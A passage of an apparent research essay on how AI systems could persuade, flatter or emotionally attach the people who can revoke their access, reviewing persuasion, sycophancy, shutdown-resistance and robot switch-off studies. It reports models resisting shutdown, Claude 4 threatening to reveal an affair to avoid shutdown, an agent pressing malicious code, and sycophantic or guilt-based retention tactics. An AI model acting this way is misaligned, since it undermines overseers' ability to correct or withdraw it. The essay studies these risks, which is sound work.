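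People seem to respond to the number of factual claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and once the researchers adjusted for it, the difference between AI and humans largely disappeared. This part of the evidence is a correlation. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about, or because a long list looks like a strong case.

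The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This is awkward for a revoker, because a long, detailed report is also what a conscientious overseer would ask for. Suppose the plumber asks her agent about the double payment and gets an answer with 37 claims. At five minutes each, checking them all would take her about three hours.

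### Donations, and what remained months later

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (about 7 pence a person) and the AI raised them by 21.3 points (about 21 pence).

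In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated their positions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

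Most of the change therefore wears off, but that may not matter much for an AI system acting to keep its access, or for a seller that wants it kept. If one conversation talks a plumber out of cancelling her agent's card, she may feel nearly as worried as before by the following summer, but the agent will have had the card all year. The fading helps her only if she reconsiders. An agent that reports every Friday also talks to her more than 40 times in ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

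### Manipulation that shows and persuasion that works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when a model is told to manipulate people, rather than to inform them as in Hackenburg's study. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

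Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction but was instructed not to deceive them. The rest talked to a model with the same goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Everyone could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

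The results differed by subject:

- **Finance.** The model had its largest effects here. With either set of instructions it changed more minds than the cards did, and it led more people to stake bonus money on the investment strategy they had settled on.
- **Public policy.** Both versions beat the cards at changing opinions and at getting people to sign a petition. Neither had a clear effect on donations.
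- **Health.** Manipulative instructions led more people to switch to the other supplement. Without those instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences people already had, and neither version had a clear effect on what they did.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model duller to talk to, since participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, which would make any model look weak by comparison.

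Results also varied by country. India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action on health and policy, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less often. These comparisons pool the experimental groups, so they don't isolate how much the AI added in each country. They do show that a shift in belief is a poor guide to what people will do, which matters here because revoking an AI system's access is an action.

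The most useful finding for oversight is that, in the policy conversations, the model changed opinions about equally whether or not its instructions called for manipulative cues. Its replies contained at least one such cue 30.3% of the time when the instructions called for them and 8.8% of the time when they did not. Some cues were associated with more opinion change, while others, including appeals to fear and guilt, were associated with less. These are simple correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested, so the direction for any single cue is uncertain.

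*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In its experiment, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some cases the chatbot was secretly pursuing an aim such as selling them something. The researchers applied four published methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did somewhat better, and their predictions correlated with the actual movement at roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

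A company has good reason to screen its agent's messages for manipulative language, because misleading people is wrong whether or not it works. But the company would learn little about whether the messages were changing its managers' decisions. A Friday summary that used no pressure, but included many facts chosen to favour the agent, could pass the screen and have more effect than one that failed.

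### Trusted advice that changed nothing

People can also trust an AI without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as human advisers.

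Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words. But participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The sample was fairly small, so a modest effect is still possible. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, compared with no advice, the AI could have done anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1.

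This looks hard to reconcile with the Save the Children experiment, in which an AI tripled the canvassers' result. The most likely explanation is that Maier and colleagues asked their AI to advise people, without giving it an aim of its own. When they asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. But in conversation it suggested giving an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers, apparently because it adapted to what each person already wanted. This agreeableness is a form of sycophancy, the subject of the next section. Maier's experiment also differed in that the sum was £97 rather than £1 and participants knew they were talking to a machine.

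If that explanation is right, high trust and large amounts of text are not enough to change what people do. Someone also has to give the system a goal, and in an ordinary business that is likely to be the seller, who writes the agent's instructions.

### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

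The experiments since then have tested only part of this. AI has clearly beaten trained humans at changing opinions, but people lose nothing by changing their opinion about British policy. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and plenty of people like giving to charity. The participants who staked their bonus in the DeepMind study did so in the hope of making money. Nobody has compared an AI with skilled humans at talking people into something that would seriously hurt them, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't defensibly cause real harm in an experiment. The forecast therefore still stands in its strict form, but the results contradict the broader reading that AI would be no better than a good human persuader in general.

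Even if the forecast is correct, it is less reassuring than it seems. A plumber who keeps a harmful agent is acting against her own interest, but the agent's reports have led her to believe that keeping it is good for her. Other revokers do benefit from continued access, even when the system is dangerous. A sales director whose bonus depends on an AI product, or a minister who has promised that AI will cut waiting lists, gains from keeping the system on while other people bear most of the risk. Persuading these revokers to do nothing would only reinforce what they are already inclined to do.

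A broader form of scepticism concerns the gap between what an AI system can do and the effects it has. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on technical progress. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they want society to rely on many defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They do not discuss persuasion in setting out this position, but it suggests that a system that can move one person by 13 points in a chat would still have to influence an organisation's decisions, which also involve budgets, committees and lawyers.

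That is a real obstacle for a system trying to get something new, such as a bigger budget or access to the payroll, but much less of one for a system trying to keep what it has, because committees are slow to withdraw things as well as to grant them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that, outside experiments, a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness, and that few people will spend 14 minutes on a stranger's argument unless they are paid. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will change election results as easily as they change survey answers. It applies less to revokers such as the plumber, who already reads what her agent writes and talks to it every working day.

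### What carries over to trained revokers

None of these experiments tested people who are trained and employed to decide whether an AI system keeps its access, and who would be held responsible for a mistake. The participants were mostly online volunteers with little reason to resist persuasion. Applying the results to auditors, safety engineers or regulators therefore requires extrapolation, and there are reasons to expect them to be either harder or easier to persuade than the participants.

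Knowing more about an issue helps a little. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they are weaker evidence of how far experts move overall, but they suggest that being well informed does not guarantee immunity. The debaters were experts in argument and had studied their AI opponent, yet eight hours of coaching made no clear difference to how well they competed with it. The experiment did not examine whether similar training would help people *resist* an AI's persuasion.

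A revoker's questions are usually easier to settle than a voter's. She can check a bank statement to see whether the agent paid an invoice twice, but nobody can look up whether Britain should adopt a policy, because the answer depends partly on values. Checking a few facts against a source that the agent doesn't control gives her a defence that the participants in these experiments lacked. She can also break off the conversation, sleep on it and ask a colleague. But the persuaders and participants were strangers to each other, and people may be easier to influence when they have worked with a system for a year and found it reliable.

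An average shift in opinion changes more decisions when more people are close to the point where they would decide differently. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 business owners, estimates of the chance that their AI agents will do harm are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and every owner above 50% cancels. Without any persuasion, 500 of them cancel. A conversation that lowered every estimate by 12.9 points would change the minds of the 129 owners between 50% and 62.9%, about a quarter of those who would have cancelled. A shift of 1.9 points, the size that remained after several months, would change 19 decisions. Points on an attitude scale are not probabilities, and trained people might move less, so the exact numbers are only illustrative. Only owners with moderate worries change their minds in this example, and those who think harm is 90% likely still cancel.

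Persuasion is therefore most likely to protect an agent's access early in a problem, which is also when withdrawing access would prevent the most damage. If an agent has paid one invoice twice and offers a detailed explanation, a little persuasion may be enough to keep its access, but no argument will be enough once it has emptied the bank account.

### Whether AI systems try to sway their overseers

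Except for Maier's, the experiments above gave the model something to argue for. They show what a developer or user could do with a persuasive system, but don't show that a system would try to influence its overseers unprompted. The DeepMind study comes slightly closer to showing this, since some of its model's replies contained manipulative cues even when nobody had asked for them, but that model had also been given a hidden goal.

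At least one attempt at persuasion has taken place outside such experiments. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of its hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried and failed to persuade the maintainer of a piece of open-source software to accept malicious code. The maintainer could reject the code but had no power over the model's access. Levy and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, also surveyed eight researchers on the danger of AI persuading the people who control it. The researchers disagreed sharply about which risks were greatest, largely because they disagreed about how well such persuasion works in different settings.

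An AI system might have a reason to influence the people who can revoke its access if it tends to resist being shut down. The usual theoretical argument for such resistance is that staying on helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all tend to protect themselves. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that a system may have several goals at once, and that one of them may be to respect what people want. Knowing that staying on would help with one goal is therefore not enough to predict what the system will do overall.

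He also examines what he considers the most comprehensive experiment so far, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models found a way to keep working between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to allow the shutdown, two of them resisted 2% of the time or less, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's figure fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

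Thorstad accepts this as some evidence of resistance, but he gives four reasons not to infer that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. First, the task involved no serious harm. Second, it was one study of one task. Third, most of the persistent resistance came from a single model, and the results for the other 12 could even count as evidence against a widespread problem. Fourth, the resistance disappeared when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. On this reading, much of the apparent resistance was confusion about which instruction to follow.

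These are good objections to the conclusion Thorstad is attacking, which is about existential catastrophe. They are weaker against the more modest worry about the plumber's agent. He expects even his opponents' critics to grant that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. A small business can lose a lot of money in such situations.

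The experiment is also limited as evidence about persuasion because the models got round a computer script, not a person. The closest case involving a revoker comes from Anthropic's own tests, described by Thorstad, in which Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless he called off its shutdown. The model tried to change a revoker's decision without the supervisor asking it for anything. But it used a threat rather than an argument, and because the supervisor was fictional, the test could not measure whether a real one would have given way.

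## Flattery and its effect on trust

An AI system can influence the person who oversees it without having a goal of its own. For example, a plumber's AI agent may tell her every week that her instructions were excellent simply because its training favoured agreeable answers. This sycophancy could lead her to trust the agent more than its work deserves, and so to keep using it for longer than she should.

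### How training rewards agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters chose. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, the model becomes more agreeable. This can happen even if nobody wants flattery and the model has no intention to flatter.

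*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) found that human raters can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests how far models protect a user's self-image, found a similar bias in the datasets developers use for preference training.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In the standard mathematical treatment, preference training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, 55% of raters prefer agreement, and β is 0.1. The odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach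 this theoretical result, and raters also reward other things, such as accuracy.

Most researchers who discussed the cause of sycophancy blamed preference training, but they rarely compared models before and after it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did so in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had published a version from each training stage. They measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, sided with the user's stated opinions, and affirmed people who asked for personal advice. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

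The three models showed some of this tendency even earlier, siding with the user on the opinion test 71% to 72% of the time after pre-training alone. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had also reported sycophancy in models with no preference training, but a later post, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, disputed this for OpenAI's models.

The correction matters to anyone hoping to fix sycophancy by changing how raters vote, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Developers choose the example answers for fine-tuning, and may choose agreeable ones because they read well. The three models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones, whose training methods are secret.

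### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on user approval seems to have made sycophancy worse in at least one commercial model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

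The updated ChatGPT model praised people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch.

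The user trial was a weak check because it repeated the error made in training. Users' approval had helped to shape the model and was then the main reason for releasing it.

Once the fault was public, OpenAI acted quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a post of 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paid users later that day. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the product had 500 million weekly users.

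So revocation worked, but under favourable conditions. The flattery was blatant enough for ordinary users to notice and complain about, and OpenAI had an older version ready, so nobody had to give up ChatGPT. A milder fault, or one with no ready replacement, could have lasted much longer. When the company withdrew GPT-4o itself that August, users protested against its removal.

OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over worrying behaviour even when user trials look good.

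### When evaluators approve wrong answers

In the GPT-4o episode, a whole company misread its users' approval. Wen and colleagues had described a related problem for individual evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, their models were better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at getting the answer right. Evaluators therefore approved more wrong answers.

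More recent work supports the broader worry that people misjudge agreeable systems. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and sycophantic models as less biased. The correction by Yang and colleagues concerns the source of the tendency and does not settle how well evaluators can detect it.

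This matters for revocation because a system often needs an evaluator's approval to keep running. An auditor who rates an agent's explanations by how satisfactory they sound does much the same job as a rater in preference training, and can make the same mistakes.

### How sycophantic current models are

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, under different instructions. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views on questions about language research 71.7% of the time. On a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, its accuracy was 59.6%. Telling the model to put accuracy before agreement raised its accuracy on this test to 81.9%, while telling it to put agreement first lowered its accuracy to 8.7%.

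A seller could therefore make the plumber's agent much more or less sycophantic by rewriting its instructions, without retraining anything.

Models don't appear to be getting more sycophantic over time. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. But the scores depend heavily on the test. SmolLM3, one of the models Yang's team studied, abandoned correct answers 43% of the time in its final version but sided with users' opinions 92% of the time. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders.

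Some sycophancy tests also count good manners as sycophancy, although an agent that says "I can see why you did that, but it was a mistake" has not misled anybody. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human comments to sound more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusions, and the comments' sycophancy scores went up. A receptive tone was also linked to high scores when the paper included answers from newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

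A long-term user may see more sycophancy than these tests suggest. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) gave models real people's conversation histories and found that the models usually became more agreeable. A stored profile of the user raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 45%. After a year with the plumber, her agent would have a lot of this context.

### What agreement does to trust

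*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on trust. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

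In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked if that was all right. The top human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o responded that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each of these people to a model that endorsed their actions or one that did not.

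People who received endorsement rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations and one of the imagined cases, they also reported trusting the model's ability 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they had been right (by about one point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations) and less willing to apologise or make changes (by about half a point).

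In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the adviser's endorsement affected their judgement of the quarrel equally in both groups. The effect was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described the flattering model that way.

Cheng's team compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, and critics have questioned this baseline. Friends might have been kinder or more critical. In reply to Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the team accepted that any single baseline is imperfect because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds that a gap between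 models and humans may reflect some broader misalignment rather than sycophancy.

These are fair objections to the claim that AI is far more sycophantic than people. They hardly weaken the findings about trust, which come from comparing two randomly assigned groups and don't depend on what a typical human would have said.

The more serious problem for the trust findings is that the experiments had no neutral adviser. The model either endorsed people's behaviour or disapproved of it, so the difference in trust could come from people liking praise, disliking criticism, or both. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that criticism matters more. They had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 get its feedback on their e-mails. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less trustworthy, less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but they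 did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one.

Too much flattery may backfire. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that trust rose with validation up to a point and then fell.

The main danger for a revoker may therefore be an agent that keeps quiet about problems, rather than one that gushes. Two agents might do equally good work, but one tells the plumber plainly that her stock list is wrong and the other works around the error without comment. If she trusts the blunt one less, she is more likely to cancel it, even though its reports would have helped her notice a problem.

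### Whether people allow for flattery

People who know an adviser flatters can discount what it tells them. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people do this in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants reported which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, and then made their choice.

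The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat.

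Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users, like the sophisticated receivers in the theory of persuasion, extract the useful information from the advice and, on average, adjust for the flattery they expect. The adjustment fails when the flattery exceeds what people are used to, or when they are naive about it. Consistent with this, people who seldom used AI moved less far from their initial leanings with the ordinary chatbot than more frequent users did.

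This is good evidence against the idea that flattery always traps people in their first opinion, but it applies less well to someone deciding whether to revoke an AI's access. The chatbots were advising on decisions that had nothing to do with themselves, and they gave plenty of opposing arguments. The plumber can discount her agent's praise, but if its summary omits the duplicate payments, doubting what the summary does include won't reveal them.

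### From flattery to a decision not to withdraw

Flattery would protect the agent's access in the way people usually fear only if the plumber liked the agent for agreeing with her, trusted it more as a result, checked its work less, and therefore withdrew access less often than she should.

Researchers have measured the first two links, at least for agreeable advisers compared with critical ones. Maier and colleagues also found that agreeable advisers seem less manipulative, which might make her less wary.

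The third link, from trust to less checking, is mostly an inference. Bo and colleagues, whose work Naveed and Fain cite, showed that sycophantic help can keep people from correcting misconceptions in a technical task. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that sycophantic AI weakened people's preference for advice from those close to them. A revoker who consults her colleagues less loses one of her best checks, but no one in the study was overseeing an AI system.

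An example shows how much the third link could matter. Suppose the agent pays five invoices twice in a year, and the plumber checks a random 20% of invoices. She has a 67% chance of catching at least one of the five. Suppose her trust then rises by 8%, about what Cheng's team measured after one conversation, and so she checks 8% fewer invoices. Her chance falls only to 64%. If a year of pleasant summaries led her to halve her checking, it would fall to 41%. A single compliment is therefore unlikely to matter much, and the important unknown is whether the effect on trust builds up with repeated flattery.

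The last step in the argument, that less checking leads to fewer withdrawals of access, is also an inference. The closest measurements are of people's willingness to use a chatbot again. Endorsement increased that willingness in Cheng's experiments, but extra sycophancy seems to have slightly reduced it in Conlon and Schwardmann's.

Flattery could also make the plumber less likely to cancel the agent without changing how much she trusts it. She chose it, gave it the company card and perhaps defended the choice to her brother, so cancelling it would mean admitting a mistake. Cheng's participants were less willing to admit fault after a model told them they were right. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Those quarrels were personal, so applying the result to a business decision is another inference.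 If it does apply, an agent that kept praising her for hiring it would make her less willing to cancel it, even if she still checked every invoice.

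## Emotional attachment and reluctance to switch a system off

A revoker who is careful about money and unmoved by flattery may still not want to switch a system off, because she has grown fond of it or because doing so seems cruel. She may also hesitate because other people feel this way and she doesn't want to anger them or lose their business. Researchers have studied people's own reluctance mostly with robots, which have a physical switch that participants can choose whether to press.

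### Asking people to switch off a robot

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had volunteers play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The volunteers first read that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

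All 38 people in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average if it had given good advice and offered it politely, and 11.8 seconds if it had given bad advice and insisted on its turn. They took about 15 seconds if it had given good advice but been pushy, and about 18 if it had been polite but given bad advice. Only eight people met the robot that was polite and gave good advice, and their times varied widely, so Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care.

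In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao cried out that it was scared and asked not to be switched off.

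Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. With so few participants, the true share of similar students who would leave the robot on after hearing the plea could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. When the researchers asked the 14 people why they had left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

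Liking the robot had less effect on participants than hearing it plead to stay on. Some participants met a chatty Nao robot that joked and said it was looking forward to its birthday, while others met a businesslike one. People liked the chatty robot more and felt more stress after deciding whether to switch it off, but they were not clearly more likely to leave it on. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when the businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, compared with six seconds when the chatty robot did.

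Bartneck's robot also begged, but everyone switched it off. The most likely explanation is that Bartneck's experimenter told people to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's only said that they could. The robots and tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose. But Horstmann and colleagues describe two other experiments that fit this explanation, in which every participant followed instructions to give a robot the strongest electric shock available or to smash a small one with a hammer. If the explanation is right, a firm could reduce the effect of a plea by deciding in advance what would end an agent's access. A manager who is required to cancel an agent's card after a second duplicate payment has much less to decide while the agent explains itself than one who is only allowed to.

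These figures show that a single sentence from a machine people had met ten minutes earlier could change what some of them did. But leaving Nao on for a few more minutes harmed nobody, so we can't infer from the figures how many people would leave on a machine they believed to be dangerous.

People can see a robot's shutdown as a death even when it has no face or voice. In an experiment reported in *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned in as if interested. A researcher then asked them to turn it off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up before shutting off. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the ordinary shutdown described it in negative terms such as "dying", compared with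 three of the 20 who saw the slow one.

Oberlender and Erel measured how people interpreted the shutdown, but did so only once, immediately afterwards. Their result still matters for revocation because the manufacturer decides what switching off looks like. A gentler ending could make it easier for people to switch the arm off. But it also led them to rate the arm as more likeable, intelligent and alive, which might make them more reluctant to scrap it.

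### When users say goodbye

Ending a conversation is also a small way of withdrawing from an AI system. Companion apps, which offer artificial friends or partners, earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extras, so their makers lose revenue when users leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. On each app, GPT-4o played the user 200 times, exchanging four rounds of messages with a character before saying it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by implying that leaving would hurt the character. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, whose maker is a public benefit corporation focused on wellness, produced no such replies. This suggests that a maker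 can avoid the behaviour, although we can't tell from the test whether the other companies designed it or merely allowed it.

The researchers then tested the effect of this pressure in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five replies modelled on those from the apps. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the neutral farewell, and for 42 to 98 seconds after the other replies. The most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell.

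Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same kind of pressure made people more inclined to stop using the app.

A delay of a minute and a half is far from a failure to leave, and every participant could see a button for ending the conversation. They had also known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt might have a stronger effect after a year. The apps could respond to a goodbye because users announced it, as more than half did in the longest conversations De Freitas and colleagues studied. The plumber can call the bank to cancel her agent's card without telling the agent beforehand.

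### What makes a system seem sentient

Several of Horstmann's participants spared the robot because they took its apparent fear seriously. People may believe on little evidence that a machine is sentient, meaning that it can have feelings such as pleasure or pain.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave Americans written descriptions of Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In one experiment, 254 people read either that Corion set its own goals and acted independently or that it could do neither. They rated the autonomous version about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale of how much it could feel and sense. In another experiment, with 256 people, describing Corion as sentient raised its rating on that scale from 6 to 69.

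Both descriptions also made people more willing to say that fairness applies to AI, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But they increased people's sense that AI may be harmful by about as much, and the sentient version increased support for banning some advanced AI. Believing that a system can feel could therefore make a revoker more protective of it or more afraid of it. The researchers did not ask anyone to switch Corion off, so the net effect is unknown. Their first result matters most for ordinary businesses, because companies advertise agents as able to act alone. The plumber's agent might start to seem capable of feeling just because it works unsupervised.

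In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's LaMDA language model, announced that it was sentient. He is the best-known person to reach this conclusion about a real system. LaMDA's replies to him had included "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) attributes his belief to the model's conversational tone, its emotional language and its ability to talk about itself.

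The same paper says that the chatbot "tricked" Lemoine. That word implies that LaMDA had an aim, but a model trained on human writing can produce sentences about its wishes and fears without having any aim. Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient even though he knew it was a language model, so technical knowledge does not reliably prevent this belief. But he was one of many testers and did not control LaMDA. Google rejected his claim and dismissed him that July. Whether or not he was right, the people who decided LaMDA's future had not spent the same hours talking to it.

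### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

People who are attached to an AI system can put pressure on whoever has the authority to switch it off, so denying them that authority does not remove their influence. OpenAI's attempt to withdraw GPT-4o is the best-documented example.

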